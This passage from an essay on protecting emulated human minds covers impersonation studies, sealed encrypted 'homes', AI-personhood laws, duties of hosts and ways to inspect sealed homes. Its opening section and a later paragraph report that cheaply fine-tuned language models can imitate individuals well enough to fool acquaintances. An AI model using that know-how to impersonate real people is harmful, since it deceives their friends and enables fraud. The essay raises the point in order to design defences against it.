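Researchers have tested whether such imitations can fool people who know the original. In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) had 114 participants hold three-minute chats with either an acquaintance or a model imitating that acquaintance. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system to imitate their lead researcher, using 434,085 messages, a personality test and a short autobiography. The system then played their game against his friends and later against him. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026)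 used ten years of a volunteer's messages and asked judges to rank real and imitated replies.

Other tests measure how well a model predicts a person's survey answers. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. In the current version of the study, they give the interviews and survey answers to Claude Opus 5.5, a recent Anthropic model. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues built imitations from people's answers to more than 500 questions and compared them with the same people in 19 new studies.

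| Test | Result for the imitation | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Acquaintances accepted it as the real person in 44% of chats | 71% for the real person; 25% for the best model that had examples but no special training |
| Wellyanto and colleagues | Judges chose it over an imitating friend in 7 of 10 rounds | Judges chose the real man over it in 13 of 20; neither result clearly differs from chance |
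| Guo and colleagues | Strangers often preferred it to the real replies | Acquaintances ranked the real replies first most often |
| Park and colleagues | 72.8% of answers correct on a general opinion survey | 79.5% when people repeated the survey two weeks later; 59.3% for always giving the commonest answer |
| Peng and colleagues | Accuracy of 0.748, where 1 is perfect | 0.746 using only facts such as age and income; 0.734 using nothing personal; 0.629 for random answers |

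The comparisons matter more than the headline accuracy figures. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites an accuracy of 71.7% for imitations built from the *Twin-2K-500* (2025) dataset, in which people matched their own earlier answers 81.72% of the time. But Peng and colleagues used the same dataset and found that, on new questions, adding hundreds of personal answers to a few demographic facts barely improved the imitations. The average correlation between people and their imitations was only 0.20.

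Park and colleagues got much better results. They closed about two thirds of the gap between the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer and the accuracy with which people repeat their own answers. They asked mostly about stable opinions on subjects such as politics, religion and family. In games played for real money, the extra information did not improve their predictions. An attacker could therefore probably predict how a digital person would vote, but might still be wrong about how they would respond to an unfamiliar threat, and could not recover a password they had never mentioned.

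Conversation is a more immediate danger. Shi and colleagues trained their best imitation on a small open model for less than $5, and a version trained on 500 examples did about as well as the best untrained one. The models in all three conversation tests are old, so current systems may do better. Evidence on how well models can copy writing style is mixed. *Catch Me If You Can?* found that models struggled to copy ordinary writers from a few samples, while *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) cites attacks that fooled authorship-checking software up to 78% of the time.

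An imitation may be less likely to fool someone who has known the real person for a long time. Brunet (2026) argues in *Identity from the Outside* that a stranger, a colleague and a spouse are different kinds of judge, because someone close to a person knows how they have changed as well as what they are like now. This is plausible, but nobody has yet tested whether an imitation could fool a spouse for a year.

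A digital person could say less, speak only to people who delete their messages, or have the home rephrase everything in a neutral style. Each of these would make an imitation of that person less accurate, but would also make it harder to keep friends. Signatures are a better defence against impersonation, though they do not stop an attacker from rehearsing in private.

### Visiting other worlds

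When the occupant visits a virtual world on somebody else's server, the home should enforce the occupant's limits itself by checking every sensation before passing it on. It could cap pain, brightness and noise at levels the occupant chose in advance, and end the visit after an agreed time in case the occupant becomes too absorbed or confused to leave.

The occupant must also be able to leave without the foreign server's help. If the exit were a door inside the foreign world, the server could show the occupant a copy of their own living room, and they might talk freely in front of the server, believing they were home. To prevent this, a home could reserve a gesture that it never passes to foreign servers, and respond to it with a secret picture that the occupant would recognize. Windows computers have long had a similar protection, in which pressing Control, Alt and Delete brings up a screen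 that ordinary programs cannot imitate.

### Isolation and guests

Under an honest host, the home would not have to isolate its occupant, even if the only safe response to a hostile host is to retreat inside and ignore all messages. Two people could each stay in their own home and have a call that felt like sitting in the same room. Each home would draw the other person and could even simulate a handshake. The homes would exchange only words and movements, so neither occupant would have to trust the other with their mind.

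The objection is largely right if the host is hostile. The host can cut the connection, and no software in the home can restore it. But the home can limit how much isolation the occupant experiences. They could set it to pause them after three days without a signed message from any of their friends, and to wake them when one arrived. Even if the host blocked contact for 20 years, they would experience only three days of loneliness, though they would still lose the 20 years. A host that could neither exploit nor torment them would have less reason to capture them, but it would also have little reason to keep their file.

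The occupant might instead want company inside the home. A friend who moved in without separate protection would need extraordinary trust in the occupant, because they would be as dependent on the occupant as the occupant had once been on the host. The friend could have their own sealed home inside the occupant's, but each layer would multiply the computation needed. If sealing took 100 times as much computation, which is optimistic at present, running the friend inside both layers would take 10,000 times as much as running them unsealed.

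| Arrangement | Computation, in unprotected people | H100s at full human speed |
|---|---|---|
| One person in a sealed home | 100 | 21 million |
| Two people in separate sealed homes | 100 + 100 = 200 | 42 million |
| A sealed guest inside a sealed home | 100 + (100 × 100) = 10,100 | 2.1 billion |

The last arrangement would need about 70 times the 30 million H100-equivalent chips assumed earlier for the whole world. If the guest had only as much computing power as the occupant, an hour for the occupant would be 36 seconds for the guest, so the two could hardly hold a conversation. Separate homes need far less computing power, but they depend on a connection that a hostile host can cut.

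An occupant who was already cut off would also have no safe way to invite anyone, since any guest would have to arrive through the host. An occupant could prepare for this by storing a companion in the home, such as a program that independent experts had examined. A fork of themselves would be more familiar company, but it would mean holding a second person captive.

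## Laws, inspection and the duties of hosts

Because the cryptography requires so much computation, most digital people would have to trust their hosts, as Christiano expects. A patient under anaesthetic is as helpless as a paused emulation, but she can reasonably trust the hospital because her family would notice if she never came out, a court would listen to them, and she could have chosen another hospital. For trust in a host to be similarly reasonable, someone outside would have to be able to notice mistreatment, the law would have to treat it as a wrong, and the digital person would need somewhere else to go.

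### How present law would treat an emulation

No court has had to decide what an emulation is. Courts would most likely start by treating it as a set of files. The owner of the files could then sue a thief, but the emulated person could not sue anyone, because only a legal person can bring a case in its own name.

A legal person need not be human. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes two leading theories of legal personhood, neither of which requires a living body. Under the orthodox theory, a legal person is anything to which the law gives rights or duties, which already includes corporations, ships and municipalities. Under the bundle theory, personhood is a cluster of separate rights and liabilities, so an emulation could presumably have some of them without the rest.

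Some American legislators want to rule out personhood for software in advance. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine states with such laws or bills and lists Idaho, North Dakota and Utah as having enacted them. North Dakota probably doesn't belong on that list, because according to Liebman its legislature removed the prohibition before passing the bill and left only a general definition of "person".

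Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* section provides that artificial intelligence and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". The Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* chapter (2024) forbids courts, the legislature and other public bodies from granting or recognising personhood for artificial intelligence, and defines a human being as a member of the species *Homo sapiens*. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would go further and declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes", but it was still in a House committee in April 2026, according to the Ohio House's *House Bill 469* page.

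| State | Meaning of "artificial intelligence" | Would the text cover an emulated human? |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho (law) | Not defined in the section | Probably, but an uploaded man could argue that he was already a person and is not asking for a grant |
| Utah (law) | Not defined in the chapter | Very probably, because the ban on recognising personhood defeats that argument |
| Ohio (bill) | Any software "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions" | Yes, on its face |

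*Definitions*, in a separate Utah Code chapter on AI policy, describes artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions. An emulation does all three, though the definition formally applies only to that chapter. Chalmers's Dave could reply that he is a member of *Homo sapiens* who has changed hardware. A judge would then have to decide whether people survive uploading. Philosophers disagree about this, and Dave's heirs would have a financial interest in the ruling.

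Ohio's bill would do the most harm to a digital person. It assigns everything an AI system earns to whoever is responsible for developing, deploying or operating it, so Dave's wages could go to his host. It also requires owners to maintain "proper oversight and control measures" for any system that could affect human welfare, property or public safety. A host that could neither read nor alter its resident might be negligent under that rule. Idaho and Utah could probably still make it a crime to torture an emulation, since cruelty laws protect animals, which are not legal persons either. Such a law would be harder to enforce in Ohio if the bill passed, because it declares AI systems incapable of feeling.

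The sponsors mostly had other concerns. Cody Maynard, who wrote Oklahoma's bill, said in Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026) that companies should not be able to blame software for, say, a car crash. An exception for emulated humans would not undermine that aim, since employers already answer for much of what their human staff do. Oklahoma's House passed the bill 94 to 2, but the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *HB 3546* (2026) shows no action after 21 April. The bill apparently did not become law, since HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order for states* (2026) quotes Maynard in June as hoping to bring back some of his ideas.

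None of these laws or bills has an expiry date. The Regulatory Review suggests requiring legislators to renew them after ten years, or to review them if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has changed. A convincing emulation of a mouse would be a good trigger for such a review. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which litigates for animals, has challenged Utah's law in court, and the case was pending in June 2026.

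Until the law changes, friends could protect a digital person through a company or trust that owned the files and signed the contract with the host. American states already allow trusts for the care of pets. The company or trustees could sue the host if it broke the contract. But the digital person would legally be the property of the company or trust, and would depend on the people running it as well as on the host.

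### Laws about brain data

In 2024 Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to neural data, which is information obtained by measuring the activity of a person's nervous system, such as a headset's readings. A destructive scan may fall outside that definition because it records the structure of dead tissue, and so may the state of a running emulation, because it comes from a computer. These laws could help the biological Dave stop a company from selling recordings of his brain, but they would probably give the digital Dave no claim of his own.

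Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information drawn from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American headset company, to delete a former senator's brain recordings. Deletion is a sensible remedy for a recording. But if the biological Dave regretted being scanned and won the same order, the court would kill his emulation, a person it had not heard. A neurorights law written with emulations in mind would let him demand the deletion of snapshots that had never run, but not of a person who was already living.

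### Ownership, copying and votes

The economist Robin Hanson, whose book *The Age of Em* describes an economy of emulations, lists costs that can make owning a worker inefficient in *The Future of Slavery*. They include monitoring, restraint, and losses from theft, rebellion, escape and sabotage. Most of these costs disappear if the worker is an unprotected emulation, because the host can read its thoughts, keep it from escaping and undo a rebellion by rewinding it. Sealing the emulation and keeping it to a single timeline would bring the costs back, so technical protection could make slavery less profitable even where it stayed legal.

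A critical reply to Hanson from Econlib (2016) argues that legal systems would not treat emulations as human because most people would not see them that way. It adds that biological humans would choose which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies woke up in, which would leave slavery as "an available option". The prediction about public attitudes could be too pessimistic for the first emulations, who would have living relatives, but it is more plausible for the thousandth copy of a stranger.

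Bostrom and Shulman would forbid anyone to put a digital mind to work without its informed consent, if it is capable of consenting. They also note that pirating software can amount to kidnapping and human trafficking when the software is a person. A theft could also ruin the victim's copies financially. Drawing on Hanson, Bostrom and Shulman point out that a group of copies might live off the skills they share, which lose their market value once somebody else can run the same mind.

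Copying causes the most trouble for elections. Suppose a thousand votes would decide a local contest, and a candidate forks a loyal supporter a thousand times for one hour on polling day. This would cost $20 million to $80 million at current chip prices, but no more than a modest campaign if computing became a thousand times cheaper. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that societies would have to change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds. They would also consider limiting the political power of illegally made copies, to remove the reason for making them.

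A milder rule would give a fork the vote after 18 years of separate life, as if it were a child. The law would have to count calendar years, because a fork running at five times human speed would live through 18 years in 3.6 calendar years. The rule would be unfair to a fork who had spent ten years in a different job and city from the original, but less unfair than giving forks no vote. Welfare payments raise the same problem, because a state that guaranteed every new adult an income could go bankrupt in a week if adults could copy themselves.

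The psychologist Lucius Caviola distinguishes digital minds that are content to serve from those that want to run their own lives, as a copy of a human normally would. He worries that people might grant the second kind full rights for good reasons and then be outvoted and outcompeted by beings who need far fewer resources to live well. Experts he surveyed with Bradford Saad expected that, within ten years of the first digital minds, about half of citizens would support giving them basic protection from harm and about a third would support further civil rights.

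Caviola tentatively suggests separate jurisdictions. Digital minds would govern themselves, and could visit or work in human territory but not vote there. In his example, humans get the Earth and digital minds get the rest of the accessible universe. This would not help the first emulations, because they would run on chips in somebody's data centre on Earth. An uploaded woman would also lose her vote in the town where her biological husband still lived. Separate government might suit a large population of created minds, but a few hundred uploaded humans would be better off keeping the citizenship they already had.

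Sandberg has focused on questions that laboratories would face earlier. In Gizmodo, he asks whether an emulation has a right to run in real time so that it can take part in ordinary society. He also asks what to do with an emulation that has rights but cannot express its wishes or has a life not worth living. The principle of analogy suggests appointing a guardian with no stake in the experiment for such an emulation, as for a patient who cannot speak.

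### What a host should owe

Rights like these need specific duties behind them. Five seem basic.

The hosting contract should set a minimum number of subjective hours per calendar day and a range of speeds. If it promised only calendar time, the host could run someone at a thousandth of human speed.

Ninety days is a reasonable minimum notice before a host stops running an unencrypted person, because sending the state takes days and the new host has to find thousands of free chips. If homomorphic encryption made the state 220 times larger, the transfer would take more than two years unless the host could store the state in a shorter form. A bankrupt host might not be able to afford 90 more days of running, which would cost $43 million to $173 million. Storing a paused person would cost only about $80,000 a month, at two cents per gigabyte a month, so the law should at least make every host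 set aside enough money for years of storage.

**The right to move.** A host could keep residents from leaving by letting them run up a debt, and at $20,000 an hour nobody would pay it off quickly. Hanson mentions that rights over a worker often turn into debts, held by someone better at motivating and monitoring the worker. Hosts should be able to sue for unpaid rent, but never hold the person as security.

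**Backups in escrow.** An independent organisation should hold a recent encrypted snapshot of each emulated person and a record of the inputs received since, under recovery rules the person has chosen. Sandberg pointed out in Live Science that an emulation restored from a backup suffers only a "partial death", so compensation could depend on how much life was lost.

**Contact.** The host should pass messages both ways without reading or delaying them, and let the person reach a lawyer.

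Hosts might respond to heavy duties by refusing residents. That would be a loss to someone with no other home, so a government might have to run a host of last resort, as some run insurers of last resort.

### Proving that someone is still running

One of Christiano's readers proposed an outside agency that would regularly check that everyone was running and punish hosts that could not show it. For a sealed person, the agency could use the design in which friends keep the counter and sign one input a second.

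1. At a random moment, the agency sends the home a random number as part of the next input.
2. The home returns the number with its current step count, and the controller signs both. The host cannot forge the reply, because the key is hidden from it.
3. The agency compares the step count with the clock. At human speed, the count should rise by 86,400 a day.

If the host secretly pauses the person for an hour, the count falls 3,600 steps behind. Running the person at five times human speed gains only four steps on the clock each second, so the host needs 15 minutes to catch up. If the agency requires an answer within a minute, the host can hide a gap of four minutes at most. With checks averaging one an hour, an hour-long pause would go undetected about 31% of the time. If the host paused the person for an hour every day for a week, all seven pauses would go undetected about once in 3,500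 tries. The host cannot build up a lead beforehand, because the friends will not sign inputs early.

The agency can test an escrowed backup without downloading the whole file. Before handing over the file, a friend divides it into a trillion blocks, hashes each one, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single 32-byte fingerprint remains. Later the agency asks the escrow holder for 1,000 random blocks and the hashes that connect them to the fingerprint, about 5 megabytes of data. If 1% of the file were missing, the holder would have a one in 23,000 chance of passing (0.99^1,000), and redundancy in the file could make up for smaller losses. Each holder should get a differently encrypted copy, because otherwise several of them might secretly share one.

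| Duty | What an outsider can check | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | Signed step counts, for a sealed person | Whether the person is well |
| Notice before shutdown | The reserve fund and the contract | A shutdown that the host is planning in secret |
| Right to move | The new host receives a state that runs | Whether the old host kept a copy |
| Backups in escrow | Random blocks match the fingerprint | Whether the holder will cooperate in an emergency |
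| Contact | Friends compare numbered messages by a second route | Short delays |

Most digital people would run unencrypted, so their hosts could read the keys they use to sign messages and fake every reply. A language model trained on a person's letters could take the weekly call from friends. Inspectors would therefore have to visit, and they could check the electricity meter. An unencrypted person draws 7 to 28 megawatts, while the imitation needs at most a few chips. A host with 20 residents and a 10-megawatt supply is not running them all at full speed. A host could still use the electricity for other work, and the test will stop being useful if emulations come to need a thousandth of the power.

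### When a sealed home hides a victim

The protections that keep a hostile host out of a home also keep out the police. A kidnapper could build a home to his own design, seal a stolen snapshot inside it and rent chips from an honest company. The company would see only ciphertext and regular payments. Bostrom and Shulman argue that society must therefore be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could run a mind, including private computers, and that digital minds may need something like child protection services.

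An ordinary occupant of an ordinary home is less of a danger, because the home lacks the computing power to run another human. It might be able to run an emulated mouse, which has roughly a thousandth as many neurons as a person, at about a thirtieth of its natural speed, so cruelty to animals would still be possible. The serious cases are homes with much more computing power, guests who move in, and programs disguised as homes.

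**Inspection before sealing** would catch many of these. Examiners would read the home's program, confirm how much it could ever run and interview the person moving in. Hosts would accept only sealed files that the examiners had signed. The program's size is fixed once it is obfuscated, so the examiners' limit on what it can hold would last. But someone could copy the readable state during the inspection, so examiners should concentrate on the program, which can be public, and leave memories alone.

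Bostrom and Shulman's forgetful inspector would reduce the exposure. They suggest publishing its source code so that all parties could check how it works. But even a report of only "crime" or "no crime" can leak secrets. A corrupt inspector could answer "no crime" if the first bit of a key was 0 and "crime" if it was 1, and 128 inspections, each revealing a different bit, would expose a 128-bit key.

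**Consented inspection** respects privacy best, but an abuser will refuse it, so it misses the homes that most need inspecting. If refusal counts as evidence of guilt, people aren't free to refuse. Consent should also come from everyone inside, including guests. Doctors who suspect domestic violence try to see the patient alone. Similarly, a home could move each guest every month to a private room where the occupant couldn't follow, and ask whether they wanted to leave. The designers would have to build this in before the home was sealed, and an abuser could still frighten a guest into saying that all was well.

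**Limited proofs** would show something about a sealed home without opening it. A zero-knowledge proof could establish that the program is an approved version, that it has room for one person and that its cap on pain has never changed. A controller whose code the examiners had reviewed could sign the same statements with much less computation. No proof could establish that nobody inside is suffering, because no one can state that as a mathematical condition. Rice's theorem also shows that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever behave in some particular way. Inspectors can avoid this limit by keeping a list of approved homes instead of searching unknown ones for crimes, but then a person with unusual needs has to wait for approval.

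| Method | Abuse it could catch | Cost to an innocent occupant |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection before sealing | Homes built as prisons, stolen snapshots, oversized homes | One dangerous moment of exposure |
| Consented inspection | Abuse of guests who dare to speak | Little, if refusal carries no penalty |
| Limited proofs | Unapproved programs, extra occupants, changed limits | Little privacy lost, but less choice of home |

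Outsiders who suspect abuse in a sealed home can do little except stop running it. Suppose one home in 1,000 hides a victim, and warning signs appear in 99% of those homes and 1% of the others. Among 100,000 homes, 99 with a victim and 999 without one would show the signs, so 91% of the homes under suspicion would be innocent. Pausing them all for a day while a court made enquiries would be tolerable and would stop any torture at once, but pausing them indefinitely would not be acceptable. The court could not free a victim unless the home had an emergency key, which a hostile government would also want. Dividing the key among courts in several countries would slow down both rescues and misuse of the key.

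The best compromise seems to be compulsory inspection of the program, a private exit for every guest and no routine reading of minds. This would not protect people whose own government controlled the examiners. They would need a certificate from abroad, so hosts should accept certificates from several independent bodies, even though kidnappers would then look for the laxest one.

### Whether to start now

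Christiano described his post as "a fun cryptography problem" and possible material for science fiction. One reader replied that humans don't need to solve the problem. The reader argued that a well-intentioned superintelligent AI could work out how to protect everyone far faster, so any effort before then is probably wasted.

The reply is right about futures in which such an AI exists and people let it govern. Early work would matter in the other futures, where a company or a government runs the first emulations with the laws and habits it already has. Digital people are also in the most danger in those futures, so the possibility of a good outcome is a weak reason to ignore those futures. There are also some mistakes that no later civilisation could repair. For example, it could not give back the years a person lost to torture by a host.

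The timing argument is stronger against particular kinds of work. Spending much on engineering an encrypted home for a human emulation is premature when neuroscientists cannot yet emulate a worm, and cryptographers are improving the necessary tools anyway for banks and blockchains. Detailed rules for hosts written now would probably fit the eventual technology badly. People who could work on this might do more good by securing computers generally or by studying the welfare of existing AI systems.

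Legal wording is easier to fix early. Legislators are now writing definitions that would make an emulated human somebody's property, and the effects of such wording can outlast its purpose. The Regulatory Review reports that a 1996 American law against using public health funds to promote gun control did not ban research on gun violence, yet funding for that research fell by 96% and stayed low for 24 years. Legislators could add an expiry date or an exception for emulated humans to each bill in one sentence. Companies that preserve brains could also change their contracts now to say who may scan a client's brain, who may hold the images and which conditions a host must meet before anyone runs the emulation.
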